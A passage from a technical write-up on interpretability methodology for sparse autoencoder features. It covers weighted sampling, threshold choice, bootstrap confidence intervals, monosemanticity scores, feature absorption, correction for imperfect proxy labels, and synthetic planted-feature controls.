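Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million, all 1,000 mention dogs, and the interpretation is "animals". Another 4,000 tokens mention animals without activating the feature, so the recall is 0.2. A researcher labels a random sample of 25 tokens where the feature fires and 25 where it doesn't. All 25 tokens in the first group mention animals. On average, only 0.1 of the 25 tokens in the second group do, so about 90 percent of such samples have none, and in those samples "animals" gets a perfect score.

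Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on samples of this kind, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation failed the extra labels test on these samples, although it had passed on all inputs. For simulated concepts present in 1 percent of inputs, doubling the labels lowered the score by 0.15 with all inputs but by only 0.003 with the mixed sample. They think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that GPT-4 had rated highly. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, makes the same criticism of explain-then-predict scoring.

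The remedy is to weight each labelled token by the number of tokens it represents, as in the earlier estimate of recall from two samples. In general, if p(x) is the probability of drawing input x in a uniform sample and q(x) is the probability of drawing it in the actual sample, its weight is

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

In the dog example, the estimated recall is 1 if no silent animals turn up, but a single one counts as 39,960 tokens and lowers the estimate to 0.02. The researcher therefore needs many more silent tokens or a better way to choose them.

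Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe one such method for image networks in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They estimate that having three raters label a whole image collection would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Instead, they use a cheap model to predict which images contain the concept, and mostly show raters images where both the prediction and the neuron's activation are high. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weight each human label by p/q, where p is the image's probability under the target distribution and q is its probability under the distribution they sampled from. The published version, *Beyond Top Activations*, reports reaching the same accuracy with about one-thirteenth as many images.

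The auxiliary model's predictions affect which images people label but don't replace their labels, so its mistakes don't bias the score directly, but they can make it unstable. If the model fails to recognize cartoon dogs and the neuron doesn't activate on them, the sample will rarely include one, and any it does include will have a very large weight. Oikarinen and colleagues add a small constant so that every image has some chance of being sampled. When no auxiliary model is available, they suggest sampling in proportion to the square of the activation, which worked less well but still much better than uniform sampling.

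### Easy negatives

Random passages are usually unrelated to whatever activates a feature, so even a vague description is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a feature fires on passages about tennis, and a judge model is given the description "sports". The test set is half tennis passages and half random ones, and 2 percent of the random ones are about other sports. The judge will be right 99 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if the description were "tennis".

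This limits what one can learn from the result that Tigges and colleagues report, in which a judge used their neuron descriptions to predict firing "with 95% accuracy vs random text". The descriptions clearly contain real information about the neurons, but descriptions that are too broad could also produce such a score. If the judge were wrong on 5 percent of passages whether or not the neuron fired, and the neuron fired in 1 percent of ordinary passages, only about 16 percent of the firings the judge predicted in ordinary text would be real.

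Tigges and colleagues also had a model use the descriptions to predict strong activations token by token. The predictions were good enough to undo 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron. This task is harder than recognizing a passage because the model has to predict where in the text the neuron fires and how strongly.

Varying the activating examples doesn't make the negatives harder. EleutherAI's detection test draws activating passages from every tenth of the activation range, so it covers both weak and strong activations. But its twenty negatives per feature are random passages on which the feature does not activate.

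Near misses are a harder test than random text and need a separate score, such as the share of near misses on which the feature fires, reported next to the share for random text. A date feature that fires on 0.01 percent of random tokens without a date, but on 40 percent of fractions and version numbers, is probably responding to something broader than dates.

### Thresholds and activation bands

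The threshold affects every score that treats firing as yes or no. Suppose the 1,000 firings in the first example fall into the activation bands below, measured as fractions of the feature's maximum. In each row, the last three columns show the scores if the threshold is at the bottom of that row's band.

| Activation band | Tokens | With the concept | Precision within the band | Precision | Recall | F1 |
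|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 300 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 400 | 365 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Above 0 to 0.2 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Silent | 999,000 | 490 | 0.0005 | | | |

F1 is highest at the lowest threshold, although half of the weakest firings are wrong. Adding a band of weaker firings raises F1 whenever the precision within that band is more than half of the current F1. With F1 at 0.66, any band with a precision above 0.33 will raise it. A researcher who picks the threshold with the best F1 will therefore often include firings that are mostly false alarms. If a person has to investigate the feature's alarms, a threshold of 0.2 may be better despite its lower F1.

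Choosing the best threshold is also a search, so the final score has to be computed on text that wasn't used to choose it. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed top fraction of each neuron's activations as firing. They usually set this fraction separately for each measure, using a small group of neurons left out of the final comparison.

Publishing the bands lets readers apply their own threshold and see where an interpretation stops fitting the activations. In this example, the description fits activations above 0.2 well and weaker ones poorly, so the weaker ones may need their own description. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method for image networks, divides a neuron's activation range into five bands and produces an explanation for each.

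The table should also include the row for tokens on which the feature is inactive. This row contains 490 of the 1,300 cases, more than any other band, and a plot of activating examples would leave them all out.

### Confidence intervals

The margin of error for a feature's precision depends on how many documents the firings came from, as well as on the number of firings. Tokens from the same document tend to be alike, so a feature that is wrong once in a document is likely to be wrong there again. For a precision of 0.81 from 1,000 independent firings, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.83. If the firings instead came from only 50 documents, with 20 in each, and were either all correct or all wrong within a document, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.92.

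Resampling whole documents, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account:

1. From the labelled sample of, say, 400 documents, draw 400 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Pool their tokens and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

If the researcher oversampled some kinds of document, they should resample each kind separately and keep its weights. To compare two interpretations, the researcher should score both on each resample and look at the range of differences between the scores. The interpretations' separate intervals may overlap even when one scores higher in nearly every resample, because the same difficult documents lower both scores.

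The bootstrap can't account for cases missing from the sample. If annotators found no misses, every resample will have a recall of 1 and the interval will have no width, even if they labelled only a few silent tokens. Papers should therefore report the number of documents that contain the concept next to the interval. With fewer than about twenty, the interval is unreliable. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the labels, because resampling repeats them.

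### Scores for monosemanticity

Researchers have also used labelled concepts to measure whether features are monosemantic, meaning that each stands for a single concept. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) introduced a score that combines how accurately the best single feature predicts a labelled concept, how far accuracy falls when the classifier can no longer use that feature, and how little accuracy improves when the classifier can use more features. The score is high if one feature predicts the concept well and other features can do little to replace it or add to it.

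The interpretation of the best feature can be correct even when the score is low. Other Arabic script features fire where the main one doesn't, so adding them would improve the accuracy and lower the score, although the main feature's description is correct. Features for related concepts can also serve as replacements. For example, a classifier that lost a feature for toxicity, one of the concepts Härle and colleagues studied, could probably still do fairly well with one for swearing.

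They also propose an SAE that uses labels during training to tie particular features to concepts. Because the training aims for a close match between those features and their labels, testing the match requires new text, and preferably labels from another source.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, take a different approach and compare a feature's activations across several labelled classes, such as topics of news articles. For each of k classes, they estimate the distribution fᵢ of the feature's activations. They average these distributions to get M, and calculate

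D = √( ( H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ) ) / log₂ k )

Here H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the feature has the same distribution in every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For example, a binary feature that is on in 80 percent of the texts in one class and 20 percent of those in another has a D of 0.53. A layer's score is the average D over its features.

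The table shows some of the scores for the language model Gemma-2-2B and two SAEs trained on it.

| Dataset | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Part of this gain may come from how rarely SAE features fire. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a feature's activations belong to one class, so a feature that fired on a single news article would get a perfect score. Larger SAEs tend to have more such features. Shuffling the class labels and recalculating the scores would show how much of the gain remains when the labels carry no information.

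A feature can also have a high D without representing a single concept. A feature with activations near 1 on sports, 2 on business, 3 on science and 4 on world news would have a D of 1, although it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a feature with clearly distinct distributions may still count as monosemantic. Their score measures how well the activations distinguish the classes, so a description such as "fires on sports" still needs its own precision and recall scores.

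They also found some practical value in the separation. They reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from a target class, and compared how selectively this suppressed the class in SAEs and in the original neurons. The SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in only 19 of 40 when the relevant features were switched off completely.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) treats the need for external labels as the main limitation of both scores and proposes a score that doesn't use them. This helps when comparing whole SAEs, because most of their features have no labelled concept. But the score can't test an interpretation, because it can show only that a feature's inputs resemble one another, not that they are about a specific concept such as tennis.

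*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues for a stricter standard: a monosemantic unit must correspond to a single variable that plays a causal part in the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation. It treats some of the other criteria as inconclusive evidence. By this standard, neither score is enough to show that a feature is monosemantic. For example, Härle and colleagues remove the feature from a classifier, which leaves the model's own computation unchanged.

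## When the feature and the labels disagree, or the labels disagree with each other

A precision of 0.6 can mean that four in ten of a feature's firings are mistakes, or that the labels miss many real cases of the concept. To find out which, someone has to read the text at the positions where the feature and the labels disagree.

### Judging a sample of disagreements

A researcher should draw one random sample of positions where only the feature fires and another of positions where only the label is positive, then shuffle both together with some positions where the feature and the label agree. Judges who know the labelling specification decide whether the concept is present at each position, without seeing the activations or the labels. The positions where the feature and the label agree keep the judges from treating every case as doubtful, and let the researcher estimate how often both are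 wrong.

Suppose a feature for calendar dates fires on all 1,000 date tokens in a sample of a million tokens, and on no others. A regular expression finds only 600 of them because it doesn't cover forms such as "March 14th", so the feature's apparent precision is 0.6. Judges read 50 of the 400 apparent false positives and decide that 48 of them, or 96 percent, are genuine dates. At that rate, about 384 of the 400 are dates, so the corrected precision is (600 + 384) / 1,000, or about 0.98. The remaining 0.02 is due to the judges' errors. Because they read only 50 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected precision runs from about 0.95 to nearly 1.

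Recall needs the same treatment. If the expression also marks 200 tokens in addresses such as "12 April Lane", and the feature doesn't fire on them, its apparent recall is 600/800, or 0.75. If judges read 50 of those 200 tokens and find no dates, the estimated recall rises to 1, although that result is compatible with as many as 14 real misses among the 200.

This still leaves out dates that both the feature and the expression miss, and finding those requires a sample of the remaining tokens. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers usually confirm the disease only in people with at least one positive test. A researcher can still compare the recall of the two detectors without judging the remaining tokens. If 984 confirmed dates activate the feature and the expression finds 600 of them, the expression's recall is 0.61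 times the feature's, however many dates both missed.

The judges decide which side is right at each position. The researcher then looks at the same cases again, with the activations visible, to find the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature error | The concept is absent where the feature fires, or present where it is silent, with no obvious pattern | Count it against the interpretation |
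| Proxy error | The judges agree with the feature | Correct the score |
| Wrong range | The feature's errors share a property, such as weak activation or a particular form of the concept | Rewrite the claim and test it on new text |
| Offset | A miss sits one or two tokens from a false alarm | Shift the labels, or score whole phrases |
| Second feature | Another feature fires on most of the misses | Report this feature's recall as it is, and test the combination separately |

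The researcher can correct the score using a random, blinded sample of the existing text. But if they read the 48 genuine dates and add patterns for "March 14th" and similar forms to the proxy, the feature's firings have helped shape the proxy, so the repaired version needs to be tested on new text.

### Feature absorption

Features can miss examples even when the labels are exact. A program can label without error whether a word starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used such labels to test Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the language model Gemma 2. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could detect its first letter from the same layer.

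Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature normally is on S words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's internal state. When Chanin and colleagues ablated it, the model became much less inclined to answer S, but ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's. They say that the "short" feature has absorbed "starts with S".

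SAE training rewards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains one unit of each. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two active features, with a total activation of 2. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the word by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is smaller, as long as the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

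Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, A, occur only when another, B, did. The SAE's unit for B stopped firing whenever A was present, and the unit for A took on the directions of both features.

To measure absorption in real SAEs, they looked for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but for which none of that letter's main features activated. They allowed several main features because a letter sometimes has more than one, which is called feature splitting. One SAE, for example, has separate features for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm because a researcher can find both features and combine them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) formally distinguishes splitting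 from absorption. In splitting, the new features divide up the old one's cases and keep its direction. In absorption, the general feature still activates, except where its cases overlap with those of a feature with a different direction, which activates instead.

For each word that the main features missed, Chanin and colleagues ablated the active features. They counted the word as absorbed if ablating one feature had a clearly larger effect than ablating any other, and that feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The rate was above zero in every language-model SAE they tested, and higher in larger and sparser ones. They consider it an underestimate because it leaves out words that several features absorb together and words on which the main feature fires only weakly.

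The method also fails in later layers, where the model has already copied the letter to the position where it answers, so ablating features at the word itself has little effect. SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, instead measures how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this measure as more consistent across layers. The version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also includes a score for partial absorption, in which the main features contribute something but less than the probe detects.

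### Misses with other causes

A miss under exact labels isn't always absorption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the first-letter test on 36 SAEs. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70 percent of its tokens. Only 19 percent of the tokens that these features missed met the absorption criterion. Many of the others were not English words. For example, the feature for B missed 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one of them was absorbed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the first letter of these verbs weakly. If so, the labels are right, and the misses come from the model's weak representation rather than from a fault in the SAE.

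They also found features that fired more broadly than their labels implied. For 55 percent of SAE-letter pairs, the feature fired on nearly all tokens that start with the letter but on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens for B included "getBean" and "listBox". Across these pairs, the features fired on 25 to 90 percent of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3 to 27 percent of tokens with it in neither place. "The letter near the start" therefore seems a better description than "starts with the letter". But the researchers thought of this description after seeing the first results, and none of the simple rules they tried matched the features closely.

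Even when another feature takes over, it may not be a special case of the first. In one SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 tokens. Other features absorbed 486 of these, and a single feature absorbed 306. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController", and only 56 percent of its firings are on tokens that start with S. Adding it to the S feature would catch many of the missed tokens but also produce many false positives. Combining features is also laborious when the absorbed words are spread across many of them. In a sparse SAE with about 65,000 features, each letter had about 79 absorbing features, and the top 26 accounted for only half of the absorbed tokens.

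A researcher can look for absorption without a probe by counting the positive tokens on which the main feature does not fire but another feature does, provided at least half of that other feature's firings are within the concept. Across the SAEs that keep a fixed number of features at each token, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based absorption rate. Across all the SAEs, the plain miss rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with absorption, so low recall alone does little to identify the cause.

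Letting more features fire at each token reduces absorption but can make the features less precise. The table shows averages over the 26 letters for three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features.

| Active features per token | Letter tokens where only a narrower feature fires | Precision of the main feature | F1 of the main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
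| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Peng and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in a model that turns text into vectors. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96 percent of the "ab" cases and 88 percent of the "ap" cases. With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature fired on only 24 and 34 percent, and separate features fired on most of the rest. In the largest SAEs, the general feature recovered. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features per text as the largest ones, so they suggest that the main cause may be too strict a limit on active features.

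It is less clear how much absorption explains outside spelling tasks. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that some SAE features stop activating when someone adds an adjective to a prompt. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, although it would be a natural explanation because the longer phrase is more specific. SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features in broadly the same way as the others.

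Papers also use the word "absorption" for different things. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a parent feature absorbs its children. An SAE might have a direction for fruit and none for apples or pears. If k kinds of fruit are present, representing each separately adds λk to the training loss, where λ is the penalty for each active feature. Using only the fruit direction adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, where α measures how much each kind differs from fruit in general. The single direction gives a lower loss when λ is above α²k / (k − 1). A researcher testing whether the fruit direction represents apples would see false alarms on pears, whereas absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense produces misses.

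For a claim about one feature, the absorbed words count as misses. Rewording the claim as "starts with S, except for words that have their own feature" doesn't help, because the description doesn't specify those words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, concludes that such gaps make a feature an unreliable detector of its concept.

### Convergent and discriminant comparison

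When no exact labels exist, researchers can compare several imperfect proxies, as psychologists have long done with tests of personality and ability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that measures of the same quality should agree even when their methods differ (convergent validation), and that measures of different qualities should not agree closely even when they share a method (discriminant validation).

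The second requirement matters because any measurement method affects the results. In one of their examples, children rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to reflect the method, perhaps including how much the children liked a classmate, far more than courtesy.

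The same comparison works for features. The table below gives invented correlations for a set of customer-service emails. Each email has two sets of labels for apology and complaint, one from a keyword list and one from human annotators. We are testing the interpretation "apologies" for both features.

| | Apology, keywords | Complaint, keywords | Apology, annotators | Complaint, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
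| Complaint, keywords | 0.35 | | | |
| Apology, annotators | 0.60 | 0.12 | | |
| Complaint, annotators | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | |
| Feature P | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Feature Q | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The labels themselves pass, because the two methods agree fairly well about apologies (0.60) and complaints (0.55). Both values are higher than the correlations between different concepts, whether those were measured by different methods (0.10 and 0.12) or the same one (0.35 and 0.20). Campbell and Fiske also asked for the pattern of relations among concepts to be the same under every method, which takes at least three concepts to check.

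Feature P matches both sets of apology labels and neither set of complaint labels. Feature Q looks almost as good as P on the apology keywords alone, but it matches the complaint keywords equally well and the annotators' labels poorly. It may respond to long emails, which are more likely to contain a word from any list. Email length could also explain the correlation of 0.35 between the two keyword lists.

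The alternative should be a concept that someone could plausibly confuse with the claimed one. For example, Feature P would look just as good if it responded to polite language in general, and only labels for politeness would show this.

How well measures agree also depends on how hard the comparison is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the rankings that different quality scores gave the same SAEs. When the SAEs were very different, the average rank correlation between the scores was 0.44. When they were similar, it was 0.08, and two versions of the same test had a correlation of −0.4. Two proxies that agree almost perfectly on ordinary text may likewise disagree on near misses, so researchers should compare them on both.

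### Correcting for known error rates

If a researcher knows how often a proxy is wrong, they can correct for it. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the necessary adjustment. Let p be the true share of positions with the concept and r the share that the proxy marks. Let s be the proxy's recall and c its specificity in the medical sense, the share of negatives that it correctly leaves unmarked. The marked positions consist of real cases that the proxy catches and negatives that it marks by mistake:

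r = s p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the earlier example, the regular expression marks 60 percent of the positions where the date feature fires. Suppose that on separately labelled text it catches 61 percent of date tokens and marks almost nothing else, so c is close to 1. The corrected precision is 0.6 / 0.61, or about 0.98, which matches the judges' result. If the expression had caught only 55 percent of dates on the separate text, the formula would give a precision of 1.09. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that impossible values like this can arise when the error rates come from data that don't represent the study sample.

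The formula can also be badly wrong with no sign of the error. Suppose 60 percent of a feature's firings are on dates written like "14 March", and the other 40 percent are on version numbers. The expression finds all of these dates, so it again marks 60 percent of the firings and the formula again gives 0.98, although the true precision is 0.6. The formula fails because it uses the expression's recall for dates in general, which is 0.61, while the recall for the dates on which this feature fires is 1. Judging 50 of the apparent false alarms would reveal the error, so a blinded sample is a safer way to correct precision.

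The formula is more useful for estimating a concept's base rate in a large corpus, which researchers need for calculating recall. For rare concepts, though, they must know the specificity very accurately. Suppose a concept is present at 0.1 percent of tokens, and a proxy has a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 99.9 percent. The proxy marks about 0.16 percent of tokens, and the formula recovers the right base rate given the correct recall and specificity. If the researcher thinks the specificity is 99.85 percent, the estimate falls to 0.017 percent, about a sixth of the true value, and the estimated recall of any feature becomes about six times too high.

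Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same sensitivity. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's recall of 208/221 and specificity of 31/32, measured in a separate study, reduces the estimate to 2.4 percent. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity was measured on only 32 uninfected people. For the same reason, a test of a rare text feature would need many thousands of labelled negatives.

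### Two imperfect proxies and no reference

Sometimes there are no reliable labels for measuring a proxy's error rates. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests for a disease by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. For features, the tests could be a regular expression and a language model's labels, and the populations could be news articles and novels.

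There are six unknowns, namely the recall and specificity of each proxy and the base rate in each corpus. In each corpus, the researcher counts how often both proxies are positive, only the first, only the second, and neither. These four shares sum to 1, so each corpus supplies three independent numbers, and the two corpora supply six. Each number gives an equation. For example, the share of positions where both proxies are positive is

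p s₁ s₂ + (1 − p)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

The equations have two solutions, which are the same except that positives and negatives are swapped. The researcher picks the one in which the proxies do better than chance.

The method assumes that each proxy has the same error rates in both corpora, and that the proxies' errors are independent. That is, once we know whether the concept is present, learning that one proxy is wrong doesn't make the other any more likely to be wrong. This independence lets the equation multiply s₁ by s₂.

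Proxies with the same blind spot break this assumption. Suppose a text contains 1,000 dates, and 400 of them are in a form that neither proxy recognizes. Each proxy independently finds 90 percent of the remaining 600, with no false alarms. Each then finds 540 dates, and 486 of these are found by both. Because the first proxy finds 486 of the second proxy's 540 dates, the first proxy's recall appears to be 0.9, and the total number of dates appears to be 540 / 0.9, or 600. Its true recall is 540 / 1,000, or 0.54. The recall estimate is too high because it leaves out the 400 dates that neither proxy recognizes.

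A perfect feature would score badly in this test. It fires on all 1,000 dates, but both proxies reject 400 of them, and the proxies seem to be 90 percent accurate. Adding a second corpus wouldn't reveal the mistake, because all six equations are needed to solve for the six unknowns, leaving none to check the assumptions. A third proxy would add spare equations that can expose some shared errors, but not a blind spot common to all three.

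Campbell and Fiske wrote that independence is "a matter of degree", and their comparison depends less on it. If two methods share some irrelevant influence, all the correlations between them rise, but those for the same concept can still be higher than those for different concepts. This difference shows only that the proxies capture something specific to the concept, and they may still miss the same 400 dates.

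Two proxies are likely to share blind spots when the design of one influenced the other, for example when annotators' guidelines repeat the patterns in a regular expression, or when both proxies are language models. The best check is to have people judge positions that both proxies label negative, including a separate sample of those where the feature fires. In this example, that sample would contain only dates.

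### When the concept is ill defined

Judges may also disagree with each other. If they agree on clear cases but have a low kappa on the disputed ones, the text may be hard to read, or the concept may have more than one reasonable meaning. One way to tell is to give the same judges the same cases again a few weeks later. A judge who is guessing will often change their answers. If each judge repeats their own answers and still disagrees with the others, the judges are probably applying different definitions.

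Annotators are likely to disagree about what counts as a "harmful request". One may include a novelist's question about poisons because the answer could help a murderer, while another excludes it because the novelist means no harm. Adding annotators would only show which definition is more popular. It is better to write down both definitions, label the text under each, and report two scores. If the feature has a precision of 0.9 under one definition and 0.5 under the other, the difference helps identify what the feature responds to. If the scores are similar, the choice of definition doesn't matter much for this feature.

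A well-defined concept can still have borderline cases. Judges may disagree about whether "the Fourth of July" is a date or the name of a holiday, but one sentence in the specification resolves this. The concept itself is in doubt when new rules keep producing new disputes, or when different ways of measuring it keep giving different results.

Campbell and Fiske describe such a case from a 1936 study by the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. A test of "social intelligence" included subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognition of mental states. These subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated somewhat more strongly with subtests of general mental alertness, at 0.29 to 0.40, even when the two subtests used different kinds of task. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the results did not support social intelligence as a separate quality. If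 the proxies for a feature's supposed concept show the same pattern, a high score against one of them supports only a narrower claim, such as "fires on names and faces".

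## Testing the procedure where the right answer is known

A mistake in any part of a validation procedure, such as the labels, sample, threshold or score, can make a wrong interpretation pass or a right one fail. Researchers can look for such mistakes by running the whole procedure on features whose correct verdict they already know. These can be positive controls, which track the concept and should pass, or negative controls, which have no real connection to it and should fail. Some studies have checked single parts of their procedure this way. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues tested their scoring measures on neurons with known concepts, and Jedryszek and Crook compared their judge with a rule that used only amino acids.

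### Artificial features

The simplest positive control is an artificial feature computed by a short program. For the date feature specified earlier, annotators could mark every date in a few hundred documents, and the program would output 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. If the procedure takes its labels from a regular expression and this feature fails, the fault is probably in the expression, the conversion from characters to tokens, or the scoring code. The program shouldn't use the same regular expression, because the feature and the labels would then share every error and always agree.

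Testing deliberately flawed versions of the artificial feature shows how sensitive the procedure is. The researcher can silence the feature on 30 percent of the dates and check that the measured recall falls to about 0.7. Making the feature fire on fractions and version numbers should lower the measured precision. If the precision hardly changes, the sample contains too few of these near misses.

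### Planted features

Synthetic data with planted features better imitates real activations, which are graded and noisy. Researchers choose a set of directions and add up a few at a time to make artificial activations. They then train an SAE on these activations and check whether its features match the planted directions. The labels contain no errors because the researchers know which directions went into each activation.

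*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset of this kind, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Each artificial activation vector is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant, the same form an SAE uses to reconstruct real activations. Some directions tend to occur together. About two-thirds of the directions also belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog.

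They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, paired each feature with the nearest planted direction, and scored its firings against the exact labels. The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the labels averaged 0.97 on the most common planted features, so the activations contained nearly all the information and the SAEs lost some of it. The labels for a real feature with an F1 of 0.88 may therefore be fine, because SAE features can score this low even against perfect labels.

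Chanin used the same data to check several standard tests of SAE quality. The positive control was a perfect SAE made from 4,096 of the planted directions and their exact activations. As a negative control, Chanin ran the tests on planted features that the trained SAEs were too small to learn. Scores on those features should not reflect how good an SAE is.

Sparse probing measures how well a few SAE features can predict a label. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers ablate the features that matter most for recognizing one class and check that related classes are unaffected. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), they train a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. They then ablate the features most associated with the unwanted concept and measure how much of the bias disappears. The table shows the rank correlation,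 across SAEs, between each score and how well an SAE's directions matched the planted ones.

| Test | Planted features the SAE could learn | Planted features it was too small to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| TPP, 10 features ablated | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | −0.64 | not tested |

TPP fails both controls. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones when using 10 features, a setting at which it otherwise looks acceptable. Sparse probing does best, although it can be too easy. When the classifier could use 16 features, it predicted single planted features with over 99 percent accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

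Planted features are identified by numbers instead of names, so Chanin could not use them to test automated descriptions. For the same reason, researchers can use planted data to check a scoring method or a search for features, but not annotators' guidelines, a regular expression or written test sentences.

### Strong reconstruction with few true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. They counted a direction as found if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In the first version of the data, all directions were equally common. Three types explained roughly 67 percent of the variance in the activations but found almost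 none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 percent. TopK fixes the number of active features for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch.

The second version is more realistic because its directions range from very common (present in about 6 percent of inputs) to very rare (about 3 in a million). All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all among the most common. Given how Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies, the most common 8 percent of directions account for about 55 percent of all occurrences. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the rare concepts, and a researcher looking for a feature that matches a rare concept may find only a poor match.

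### How far planted data resembles a real model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on planted data has little chance of working on a real model, because planted data satisfies the SAE assumption that concepts are directions. They also point out that their data reproduces known problems, such as SAE features predicting labels less well than trained classifiers do. This is some evidence that the data is realistic, though they included hierarchy and correlation in it partly because earlier work had linked both to SAE failures. They warn that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly real ones correlate, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns".

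Planted data can also be harder than real activations in some respects. The planted data in Korznikov and colleagues' study has one active direction for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Their SAEs with 160 active features on the language model Gemma-2-2B have one active feature for every 14 dimensions, although the number of concepts truly active in the model is unknown. The crowding of active directions in their planted data may explain some of the failures on it.

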